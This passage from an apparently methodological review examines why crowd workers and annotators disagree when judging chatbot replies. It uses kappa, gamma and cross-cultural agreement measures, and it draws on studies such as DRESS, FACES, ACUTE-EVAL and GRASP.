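| *FACES* | A, B, tie | The same 3 annotators on every item | Fleiss' kappa 0.62 and 0.58 | Not given |
| *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue* | A, B, tie | 2 people and an algorithm | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 and 0.59 | Not given |
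| *TaP* | A, B, tie | Human annotators in pairs | None | Nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | A, B | 16 experts, 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 | 71% |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | A, B | Panels of annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 | 72% |
| Lubrano and colleagues | A, B | 3 annotators | Cohen's kappa −0.02, 0.21 and 0.23 | 58% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 grades | Vetted annotators, 3 to 5 per item | Weighted Cohen's kappa 0.89, after filtering | Not given |
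| *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences* | Ratings | 3 outside annotators | Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 | Not given |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Ratings | 468 crowd workers | Alpha 0.32, each worker against the average of the others | Not given |
| *MSI-Bench* | Pass, fail | 11 crowd workers | Kappa 0.56 | 79% |

*FACES* is the closest match in format, and its kappas are far higher than those of the DRESS evaluation. But in *FACES* the same three people judged every item and one system won about three quarters of them, while DRESS had 64 judges and much smaller leads. Comparing a kappa for three answer options with a kappa for two is even riskier. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, another teaching page, explains that merging answer categories can raise or lower kappa, depending on how the categories are related.

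The same judges can also agree more on some questions than on others. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. The three annotators in the study by Lubrano and colleagues barely agreed on which reply the user had preferred, but they reached kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on yes-or-no questions about the same conversations. That comparison covers only seven conversations, but together with the kappa of 0.56 that crowd workers reached on pass-or-fail checks, it suggests that low agreement on preferences doesn't necessarily mean the judges are incompetent.

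Three figures in the table are poor measures of agreement between people. In the study of user engagement, one of the three "raters" was the algorithm that created the data, so kappa partly measures the algorithm's accuracy. *TaP* gives only raw agreement, and the corresponding kappa depends on how often raters choose each answer. For example, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if they choose A, B and a tie equally often, but 0.60 if they never choose a tie and split evenly between A and B.

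The highest figure, 0.89, is the most misleading. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most, then removed the item if those three were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. This filter would produce high agreement even from random answers. If three people each picked one of the six grades by rolling a die, the filter would keep 28% of the items, and quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, would be 0.83 on those items. The filtering makes sense for training data, where developers want clear examples, but the resulting kappa does not measure how much the original annotators agreed.

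### Correlation as a second measure

Amidei and colleagues argue that strict agreement is the wrong test for generated text, because two people can hold different but equally valid opinions of how fluent or useful a text is. They think it matters more whether one judge's scores predict another's, so they propose reporting a correlation coefficient alongside kappa.

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma measures how well two judges agree on the order of texts. It leaves out any pair of texts to which either judge gave equal scores. If the judges put C of the remaining pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, gamma is (C − D) / (C + D).

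Kappa can be modest even when raters rank items almost identically. A clear example is Flickr-8k, a collection of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but gamma, which measures agreement in ranking, was 0.98. The experts differed mainly in how generously they scored. When they disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third higher scores than the second.

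In a pilot study, seven judges assessed ten questions taken at random from SQuAD, a collection of paragraphs with questions about them. The three native English speakers had a kappa below 0.4 and a gamma of 1 on fluency, while the other four judges had a gamma of 0.27. Amidei and colleagues infer that each native speaker had a firm idea of fluency, but that their ideas differed.

The third case, QG-STEC, contains questions from four systems, which six judges scored in pairs. Kappa was low, but average gamma was mostly large. Gamma was also used to find judges who might have misunderstood a criterion. Two judges correlated poorly with a third on the variety of the questions, although the third correlated well with others.

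Krippendorff had already objected to this use of correlation. Correlation measures how well a line, Y = a + bX, predicts one judge's scores, Y, from another's, X, whereas agreement requires Y = X. If one judge always scores two points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly but the judges never agree.

When one judge consistently scores responses two points lower than another, the effect on a comparison of systems depends on the study design. If both judges score the same two systems, the difference cancels out. If each judge scores a different system, the harsher judge's system scores two points lower than it would have with the other judge.

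Small studies can also easily inflate gamma. Suppose one judge accepts nine of ten questions as fluent, and another accepts five at random. If the question that the first judge rejected is among the second judge's five rejections, gamma is 1. Otherwise it is −1. These judges have an even chance of a "perfect" correlation without any shared standard, so the result for ten questions in the pilot study is weak evidence. In QG-STEC, one pair of judges had a gamma of −1 on one criterion, and Amidei and colleagues note that their average would rise to 0.72 without the minus sign. But the sign matters, because judges who put texts in opposite orders cannot both be right about which is better.

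### Correlation in the DRESS evaluation

Judges who differ in strictness can still show a high correlation, but reporting a correlation instead of kappa does not help much when kappa is near zero. In the simplest case, two workers choose between two options, A and B, with no ties, and each chooses A half the time. Let a be the share of items on which both choose A.

1. They must also both choose B on a share a of the items, so observed agreement is 2a.
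2. Chance agreement is 0.5, so Cohen's kappa is (2a − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4a − 1.
3. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the covariance of the two workers' answers is a − 0.25, and each worker's variance is 0.25.
4. Pearson's correlation, the covariance divided by the variance, is therefore also 4a − 1.

Cohen's kappa and Pearson's correlation differ when two workers choose the same answer at different rates. If a strict worker accepts 20% of replies and a lenient one accepts the same 20% plus another 40%, kappa is 0.29, Pearson's correlation is 0.41, and gamma is 1. With two options, however, kappa and Pearson's correlation are both proportional to the covariance between the workers' answers, so both are zero when one worker's answers do not help to predict the other's.

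The coefficients could also differ because the DRESS evaluation had three options, and a correlation can treat a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. If a win for DRESS scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the correlation is highest when workers declare ties regardless of the item. In that case, if the published kappas pool all six comparisons, the correlation between two judgments on the same item could be at most about 0.19 for appropriateness and 0.08 for informativeness. On the scale that Amidei and colleagues use for correlations, the first is "small" and the second "negligible".

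Differences in workers' strictness are unlikely to mask much more agreement, because they largely cancel out when each worker compares two responses. Workers also shared too few items to calculate a useful correlation for individual pairs of workers. The 64 workers form 2,016 possible pairs, but the 300 items supply only 900 pairs of judgments per criterion, so two workers had on average less than half an item in common.

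### What to report beside kappa

A reader can tell why kappa is high or low from the observed agreement and the share of each answer. *FACES* also compares people's preferences with those of an AI judge. The people and the judge agreed 74.7% of the time on one set of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, and 71.7% of the time on the other, with a kappa of 0.44. Kappa is lower on the first set, despite the higher raw agreement, because chance agreement was about 63% there and 49% on the second.

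In the extreme case, called the kappa paradox, kappa is very low even though annotators almost always agree. Two annotators who checked test situations for *PairPref* (2026) agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0. *PairPref* tests how AI assistants use what they remember about people's preferences.

The share of each answer also shows whether skewed ratings could explain a low kappa. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) attributes its very low Fleiss' kappas to most ratings being 4 or 5, and prefers a coefficient that adjusts for such skew, which gives 0.79 to 0.92. This explanation does not apply to the DRESS evaluation, whose answers were evenly spread.

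A confidence interval shows how precise a kappa estimate is. The interval in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* runs from 0.335 to 0.505, so agreement could be either "fair" or "moderate". The study of research reports has 5,651 comparisons, so its interval is narrower, from 0.412 to 0.444.

A report should also include the number of items, the number of workers, how many workers judged each item, and whether the authors removed any judgments before calculating kappa. The study of research reports provides most of this, along with observed agreement and a separate kappa for each topic. Han and colleagues give the share of each answer and the numbers of items and workers, but not observed agreement or a confidence interval. Publishing the individual judgments, with an anonymous code for each worker, would let readers calculate all of these figures.

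## Why workers disagree about appropriateness and informativeness

More than 90% of the variation in the DRESS judgments was disagreement about the same items. There are four possible causes. The two replies may be about equally good, people may want different things from a reply, the question may be unclear, or some workers may answer carelessly. Fleiss' kappa falls in all four cases, but each cause leaves its own pattern in the answers, and a researcher who plans ahead can test for it:

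| Cause | Pattern of answers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The replies are about equally good | Many ties and even splits; workers change their own answers | Include items where one reply is clearly better |
| People want different things | Few ties; each worker gives the same answer again | Have workers judge some items twice |
| The question is unclear | Workers repeat their answers, but a new wording changes them | Reword the question for some workers |
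| Some workers are careless | Wrong answers even on obvious items | Add control items with a known answer |

### Replies that are about equally good

Suppose someone writes, "My train never came, so I missed my job interview." One model's reply is, "Oh no! Can you ask them for another date?" The other's is, "That's awful. Maybe they'll let you reschedule." Both replies offer sympathy and suggest rescheduling, so some workers will call it a tie. Others will pick a reply because they like a phrase in it, and might pick the other one next week.

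People sometimes change their minds about which reply is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants use what they remember about a person, ten participants compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were especially likely to change choices they had first marked as "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

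Reading behaviour also suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision rather than from clicking without reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who disagreed with others were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses at least twice.

Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from close calls by measuring agreement on items that differ widely in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) did this with six AI systems that write long answers to research questions. Several of the systems were about equally good, and agreement among the human judges was low. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis covered only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor.

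For this check, the researcher has to choose the clear-cut items without looking at the workers' answers, because a subset chosen for high agreement will show high agreement whatever the cause. If the better reply always comes from the same system, the kappa paradox can keep kappa near zero even when workers agree, so the share of workers who choose the better reply is more useful than kappa.

Close calls were probably common in the DRESS evaluation, because all seven systems were based on the same small model and workers declared a tie in more than a third of judgments. Han and colleagues also scored the systems with MaUdE, an automatic measure of how well replies fit their context. DRESS scored 0.858, and its six rivals scored between 0.821 and 0.860. But two systems with the same average can give very different replies to the same message. Workers declared ties on appropriateness in 25%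 of comparisons between DRESS and CVAE, whose MaUdE scores were almost identical, and in 47% of comparisons between DRESS and AdaLabel, whose scores were further apart. Nobody can tell from these averages how many of the 300 items were close.

### People who want different things from a reply

A user asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider and was 356 words long. The other was 53 words long and began by saying that it depends on the person's taste. A worker who wants help with the decision may prefer the long response, while a worker who wants a quick answer may prefer the short one. Neither needs to hesitate, so ties should be rare, and each should make the same choice again if they see the item a second time.

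The example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who studied two collections of comparisons between chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five did. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers picked out the pairs on which annotators preferred opposite responses, leaving out those where everyone had declared a tie or only a slight preference. That gave 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by the apparent cause of the disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause, and the most common were these:

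| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their method cannot fully support this conclusion, because they inferred the causes by reading the items, and none of their ten categories covers careless annotation. If one annotator chooses at random between a long and a short response, a resulting disagreement still looks like one about length. The sample also contains few close calls, because the selection removed many of them. The study shows that there is usually a sensible reason why two people might have chosen differently.

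Repeat judgments test this more directly, since they show whether workers make the same choice again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a simple relation between the two kinds of disagreement. For one item with two possible answers, A and B, let q be the probability that a particular worker chooses A, and p the average of q over all workers.

1. Two different workers give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p).
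2. One worker who judges the item twice gives different answers with probability 2q(1 − q).
3. Averaged over workers, this is 2p(1 − p) minus twice the variance of q.
4. The gap between the two rates is therefore twice the variance of q, which measures how much workers differ in their lasting preferences.

If 60% of answers to a comparison are A, two different workers disagree 48% of the time. If workers also change their own answers 48% of the time when asked again, they have no lasting differences and are all wavering or guessing. If they change their answers only 8% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between workers.

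The gap cannot be negative, so on average, different people agree with each other no more often than one person agrees with himself or herself. This limits how high kappa can be. If the 68% self-agreement from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held for a choice between two equally popular replies, kappa could not exceed (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36, however similar people's tastes were.

The calculation assumes that workers judge the item afresh the second time. Workers who remember their first answer will look too consistent, as will those who always click on the left, unless the researcher swaps the two replies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) guarded against both problems. Annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. No repeated rating differed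 from the original by more than one point. Between annotators, however, the correlation was 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. The annotators were fairly consistent in their own judgments but still differed from one another, although one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale.

Steady answers do not prove a difference in taste, because a worker who misunderstands the question will misunderstand it in the same way twice.

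### Questions that workers read differently

Suppose the message is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the two replies are "Sydney, which has over five million people and a famous opera house" and "Canberra." A worker who thinks "informative" means "full of details" chooses the first, and one who counts only correct information chooses the second. If the question asked which reply gives more correct and useful information, the first worker would probably switch, but a worker who chose the Sydney reply because they like chatty replies might not.

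In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) reworded a question for crowd workers who scored responses instead of comparing them. Eighteen workers scored the same 40 responses to ten Twitter conversations, and the researchers calculated kappa for each of the 153 pairs of workers. Agreement was fairly high on how appropriate a response was overall (0.63) and on how well it stuck to the topic (0.57), but only 0.12 on "How specific is the response to some context?" The researchers suspected that workers found the term hard to grasp. In a second trial, they asked "How common is the response?" instead, explained the question more clearly and gave more intuitive examples. Kappa rose to 0.31.

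Lowe and colleagues call the reworded criterion informativeness, and their result suggests that wording could explain part of the low agreement on informativeness in other studies. But they changed the question, the explanation and the examples together, so it is unclear which change helped. Commonness is also different from informativeness. For example, "My dog files his own taxes" is a very uncommon reply to somebody whose dog hides under the bed, but it gives the owner no useful information. The new question may have increased agreement because it was easier, without measuring what the old one was meant to measure. The researchers eventually dropped the question and asked only for an overall score.

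Wording also affected agreement when workers compared whole conversations. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tested 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was. For each of two dialogue tasks, they picked one pair of conversations in which a human was clearly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot, and collected about 20 answers to every question. They measured agreement as the share of workers who gave the most popular answer. The share was 86.7% when workers had to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and name the more interesting one. It was 69.6% for "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?"

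Those shares mean that 77% and 58% of worker pairs agreed. With about 20 answers to each question, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The question with the higher agreement probably owes some of its lead to luck. All the answers to a question also concerned a single, easy item, so the test cannot show how the wording would perform on close calls or what kappa it would produce across many items.

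Li and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee that workers understand a question as intended. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) still reused the exact wording of their winning questions, because Li and colleagues had optimised it for agreement.

The answer format matters too. In an experiment that other researchers have since repeated, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had four groups of 40 crowd workers judge the readability and coherence of replies in 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two groups could give a reply any number from 0 to 999, with a human reply as the reference point. Its value was always 100 in one group and came from an automatic formula in the other. The researchers measured agreement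 with the intraclass correlation:

| Format | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Free number, reference value from a formula | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Free number, reference value of 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These figures seem far better than the DRESS kappas, but they almost certainly measure the reliability of a whole group's average, not of a single worker. When Santhanam and Shaikh split each group by whether workers had judged dialogue systems before, neither part had a higher value than the full group, as one would expect if reliability grows with the number of people averaged. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single worker a reliability of 0.03 to 0.32, with six of the eight values at 0.11 or less, which makes one crowd worker's opinion of a reply about as unreliable here as in the DRESS evaluation.

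Workers who saw a reference value gave nearly the same scores for readability and coherence, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the 6-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If they are right, anchoring raised agreement between workers but made them distinguish less between the two qualities.

In all four formats, workers who had never judged dialogue systems before agreed more than those who had. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that experienced workers may bring fixed ideas from earlier studies, which would fit with the field's many definitions of the same criterion. But part of the difference comes from group size. With a reference value of 100, agreement on readability was 0.95 among 33 newcomers and 0.38 among seven experienced workers. Thirty-three workers like those seven would have reached about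 0.74. When the reference value came from a formula, the groups were closer in size, and the 22 newcomers still agreed more than the 18 experienced workers (0.83 to 0.52).

### Workers who answer carelessly

Workers sometimes disagree because some of them guess. Suppose one model answers the question "What time does the library close?" with "At eight on weekdays" and another answers "Library the yes I am close." A vote for the second reply cannot be a matter of taste. A worker who guesses will choose it half of the time if there is no tie option, and will choose just as randomly on every other item.

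The effect of guessing on kappa is easy to calculate for two options. Suppose a share c of the workers choose at random and the rest answer carefully.

1. Two workers on the same item are both careful with probability (1 − c)².
2. Any pair that includes a guesser agrees half of the time, which is no better than chance if both options are equally popular.
3. Agreement above chance, and with it kappa, therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − c)².

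If 30% of workers guess, the factor is 0.49, and a kappa of 0.4 falls to 0.20. The win rate suffers much less. If 60% of careful workers prefer one system, its win rate falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. (With this uneven split, kappa falls slightly further, to 0.19.)

Guessing alone is unlikely to explain the DRESS kappas. The three answers there were almost equally popular, so the same factor applies if guessers pick each equally often. For kappa to fall from 0.4 to the 0.09 reported for appropriateness, 53% of the workers would have had to guess. The 0.04 for informativeness would require 68%, even though the same people answered both questions on the same screen. But if careful workers would have reached a kappa of only 0.2 on appropriateness, a third of the workers guessing would be enough.

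A control item is an item with an obvious answer, such as the one about the library, that the researcher mixes in with the rest. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, every worker first compared a human conversation with one involving a weak chatbot. Li and colleagues discarded all answers from workers who preferred the chatbot or never gave a reason for their choices. They found one control item a reasonable compromise between cost and quality.

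With two options, however, a guesser passes one control item half the time. If 30% of workers guess, one control item lowers their share among the remaining workers to 18%, and the kappa in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.27. A second control item lowers the share to 10% and raises kappa to 0.33. Control items help only if some workers guess all the time. If everybody's attention lapses on 30% of the items, kappa falls by just as much, but there are no bad workers to remove.

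Control items can also rule out carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, which should get the highest similarity score of 5. Annotators gave them a 5 in 46 of 48 judgments and no lower than a 4 in the other two. They were evidently paying attention, so their weaker agreement about similarity of meaning must have had another cause. In a pairwise comparison with a tie option, two identical replies would provide the same check.

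Speed is a poor substitute for control items, partly because people get faster as they learn the task. Santhanam and Shaikh expected slower workers to agree more, but in two of the four formats the faster ones did. (They count the 6-point scale as a third such case, although three of their four figures for it show slower workers agreeing more.) In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets, and the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. Kappa was stable while speed increased the most, and fell most steeply later, after speed had levelled off.

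Han and colleagues screened workers by their past record, but they describe no control items. A good record makes constant guessing less likely, but it is weak evidence of how closely a worker read 14 pairs of rather similar replies.

### Disagreement that remained after better instructions

Unclear evaluation questions don't seem to be the main problem, since agreement can stay low even after researchers improve the instructions. In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) refined guidelines for judging human-written and computer-generated questions about a paragraph of text. In each of three rounds, two of the researchers and two volunteers judged 30 questions, and then the researchers revised the guidelines. Seven people then used the final version to judge ten more questions. Agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion, and the lowest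 value was 0.11.

The annotators discussed their answers afterwards, and the authors identified five sources of disagreement:

- Style and taste: some British annotators disliked "in what city" and wanted "in which city".
- Background knowledge: "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to people who knew the Time Lords of the television series *Doctor Who*.
- Personal assumptions: "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to those who assumed that every team finishes it.
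- Inferences: one text stated that a Bible was printed in Paris, and annotators disagreed on whether it answered a question about where the Bible was first published.
- Attention to detail: some people did not notice that a question about the "Palace of the Four Winds" had turned the winds into windows.

The authors consider such differences part of human language, and they cite earlier work in which two experts disagreed about grammar despite a 449-page manual. But not all of their own examples support this view. Missing the word "windows" is a mistake, and a rule on whether to count things that a text merely implies could settle the argument about the Bible. Only the differences in taste and knowledge seem impossible to resolve with instructions. The last round had ten questions, so the kappas are rough estimates.

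How far instructions can help seems to depend on the criterion. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, had three people judge each response from AI assistants for Korean cars. Korean marks politeness mostly in the endings of verbs, so annotators could check it almost mechanically. Other criteria required an opinion on how a good conversation should go:

| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
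| Casual speech level | 0.95 |
| Suitable reaction to a harmful request | 0.82 |
| Polite everyday speech level | 0.80 |
| Formal speech level | 0.65 |
| Suitable reaction when the user doubts an answer | 0.35 |
| Asking back when a request is unclear | 0.33 |
| Conciseness | 0.27 |

The figure for conciseness is Krippendorff's alpha, and the others are Fleiss' kappas.

Jeong and colleagues found disagreement in 696 of the 1,908 instances in their first round and attributed it mainly to ambiguous definitions. They discarded those instances, clarified the guidelines and ran a second round in which annotators had to explain their answers in more detail. They do not report separate kappas for the two rounds, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even with clearer guidelines, agreement on open-ended criteria stayed low. Appropriateness and informativeness, as Han and colleagues used them,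 are more like these open-ended criteria, such as whether a response asks back at the right moment, than like criteria about verb endings.

### Error to reduce or information to keep

Researchers differ on how to handle the disagreement that remains, and many treat it as measurement error. The best argument for this view is that an average is only meaningful if everyone has answered the same question. If half of the workers count details and the other half count correct facts, a win rate for informativeness describes neither quality, and hiring more workers will not change that. The 696 instances in *LoCar* show how common this problem can be, and that researchers can find it by asking annotators for reasons. Discussion can also help. Amidei and colleagues mention an earlier project in which three annotators repeatedly discussed their criteria and reached an agreement of 0.94 on one of them.

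Amidei and colleagues nevertheless object that a different group might have reached a different standard through discussion. More fundamentally, a dialogue system has to please people who have read no guidelines. If researchers train workers to share one taste, or remove those who don't, the workers' judgments no longer predict what users will like. Lowe and colleagues, for example, removed every worker whose kappa with the others was below 0.2, which excludes people who guess but also attentive people with unusual preferences. Amidei and colleagues add that agreement is easiest to reach on very simple or obviously bad sentences, so developers who aim for high agreement may reward dull language. They would regard very high agreement as a possible sign that the instructions were too restrictive.

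*Whose Gold?* (2026) describes research that treats disagreement as useful information rather than error. The practical case for this approach rests largely on the problems that arise when developers train AI models on majority votes. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. A text that three out of five people find offensive gets the same label as one that offends all five, and a model trained on such labels becomes overconfident about borderline cases. When they also trained models on the vote shares, the models' confidence better matched how divided people were, and their accuracy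 did not fall.

Vote shares can mislead when some annotators guess. If 30% of annotators guess at random between two labels, a text that every careful reader finds offensive will get a split of about 85 to 15. A developer who treats all disagreement as information will then train the model to be uncertain about an obvious case.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence on how much disagreement is of this random kind. It compared labels from AI models with those from people in 14 studies. The models agreed with people much less often on texts that people had disagreed about. They also disagreed more with one another on those texts, which careless clicking by humans could not have caused. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or in the instructions. Ambiguous instructions are a flaw that researchers should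 fix, but ambiguity in a text may be exactly what they want to know about, so the finding partly supports both sides.

Han and colleagues attribute their low kappas to differences between workers, which assumes that the disagreement is more than noise. They could have tested this by showing 200 of the screens to the same workers again a few days later, which would have cost $50 at $0.25 a screen. Different workers agreed on appropriateness about 40% of the time. If workers had repeated their own answers 70% of the time, it would have shown that most of them had real opinions, or at least a settled reading of the question. If they had repeated them only about 40% of the time, they would have disagreed with themselves as often as with each other, so differences in culture and training could not explain the low kappa.

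## Cultural and training differences between workers

One explanation for why crowd workers often disagree on subjective tasks is that they differ in culture and training. Cultural variance is the part of their disagreement associated with country, language or social group, and training variance is the part associated with what they have learned or practised. If culture matters, two workers from the same group should agree more often than two from different groups. Agreement should also rise once everybody has had the same training, if training matters.

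How far a cultural divide lowers kappa depends on how often workers from different groups judge the same item. Let s be the probability that two workers on an item belong to the same group. If all groups use the answers in the same proportions, kappa for the whole study is

κ = s × κ(within groups) + (1 − s) × κ(between groups)

Suppose a study has two groups of equal size, with a kappa of 0.4 within each group and 0 between them. Overall kappa is then 0.2, and recruiting from only one group would double it. But if kappa is 0.1 both within and between the groups, recruiting from only one group would leave it at 0.1.

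### Facial expressions in three cities

Han and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues as showing that differences in culture and training can cause low agreement. Wong and colleagues present evidence about culture, but their remark about training comes from the introduction, and their experiment did not compare workers with different training.

In the experiment, workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched videos of facial expressions and marked which of 30 emotions they saw in each, or "unsure". The videos, the platform and the form were the same in all three cities, and at most two workers per city judged a given video. Each viewing counts as 31 yes-or-no judgments, so the paper's four million judgments come from about 127,000 viewings of 38,499 videos.

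Within a city, ordinary kappa measures how well two workers agree on a label. To compare cities, Wong and colleagues introduce the cross-replication kappa, which uses only pairs of judgments with one from each city:

κx = 1 − Do / De

Do is the share of these pairs that differ when both judgments are of the same video. De is the share that differ when the two judgments can be of any videos. As with ordinary kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

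A low κx has two possible meanings. The cities may have different standards, or workers may disagree with everybody, including their neighbours. The normalised version separates the two by taking agreement within cities X and Y into account:

normalised κx = κx / √(κX × κY)

If workers in two cities judge by the same standards, κx equals the kappa within each city, and the normalised value is 1 even if all three kappas are low. For a label that both cities use equally often, the normalised value is simply a correlation:

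1. For a given video, let qX and qY be the shares of workers in the two cities who would choose the label. Let p be the average share, which is the same in both cities.
2. Agreement between the cities exceeds chance by twice the covariance of qX and qY.
3. Agreement within a city exceeds chance by twice the variance of its own q.
4. The largest possible excess is 2p(1 − p) in all three cases, so it cancels out. What remains is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which is the correlation between qX and qY.

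The table below gives the results for three labels and the medians for all 31 labels. The first three columns of numbers are kappa within each city. The other three are the cross-replication kappa, with the normalised value in brackets.

| Label | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City–Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City–Budapest | Kuala Lumpur–Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | −0.03 (−0.06) | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) |
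| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 (0.21) | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.96) | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.80) |
| Median of 31 labels | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.21 (0.74) | 0.18 (0.86) | 0.15 (0.48) |

The results for "contentment" fit the cultural explanation. Workers within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other about it, with an average kappa of 0.54, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. Workers in each city shared a fairly consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but the two ideas were unrelated. Mixing the two groups in equal parts would have lowered kappa to about 0.25.

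Differences between Mexico City and Budapest explain little of the workers' disagreement about "awe". Kappa was only 0.12 within each city, so workers disagreed even with people from their own city. The normalised value between the cities was 0.69, which means that the two groups mostly saw awe in the same videos. Mixing them would have lowered kappa only from 0.12 to about 0.10.

The medians suggest that awe is the more typical case for these two cities. Living in the same city did not make workers agree more. The median kappa was 0.17 for two workers in Mexico City and 0.18 for a worker from Mexico City paired with one from Budapest.

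Workers in Kuala Lumpur had the highest kappa of the three cities on all 31 labels, and on several labels they hardly agreed with workers in the other cities. Culture could be the reason, but each city supplied only one group of workers, who may also have shared other influences, such as training. For example, the results might look the same if a supervisor had told the workers in Kuala Lumpur to choose "contentment" for any relaxed face. Wong and colleagues warn that if a crowd agrees much more than trusted annotators do, the reason may be collusion or overly simple guidelines, though they do not suggest that this happened in Kuala Lumpur.

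The normalised value also becomes unreliable when agreement within a city is close to zero. For "shame", where Mexico City had a kappa of 0.02, the normalised values were 2.15 and 2.31, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. A kappa of 0.04, as for informativeness in the DRESS evaluation, would cause the same problem.

It is unclear how much of this applies to dialogue. An emotion word may bring a different face to mind in each city, whereas the workers in the DRESS evaluation compared two English sentences. In their introduction, Wong and colleagues also mention a task much closer to that evaluation, in which people compare two versions of a product. They put typical agreement on that task at 0.3 to 0.5, far above 0.09 and 0.04. Their paper therefore supports the general claim that crowd workers can disagree a lot, but it does not show that kappas as low as 0.09 and 0.04 are normal for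 preferences.

### Chatbot conversations judged by different groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, applied the cross-replication measure to chatbot conversations. In their first dataset, 104 people in the United States each judged whether 350 conversations were safe. In the second, about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged the offensiveness of social media comments, with at least three people from each region per comment. The measure of agreement within a group was Krippendorff's alpha, and the comparison was between each group and everyone outside it. Averaged over the groups, the results were these:

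| Task | Groups | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Three age groups | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Men and women | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Five racial or ethnic groups | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Offensiveness of comments | Three age groups | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| Offensiveness of comments | Eight world regions | 0.124 | 0.105 |

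Only region made a visible difference, and agreement among workers from the same region was still only 0.124. Restricting the study to one region would therefore have left most of the disagreement.

Some smaller groups differed more than the averages suggest. White men agreed with one another more than with other people (0.218 against 0.173), mostly because they tended to call conversations safe. Asian women agreed with one another less than with other people (0.073 against 0.134), the opposite of what the cultural explanation predicts. But each group had only nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested many combinations of characteristics, and of these two results, only the one for White men remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

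Safety also differs from appropriateness. Two people may disagree about whether a political remark is harmful but agree that it answers the question.

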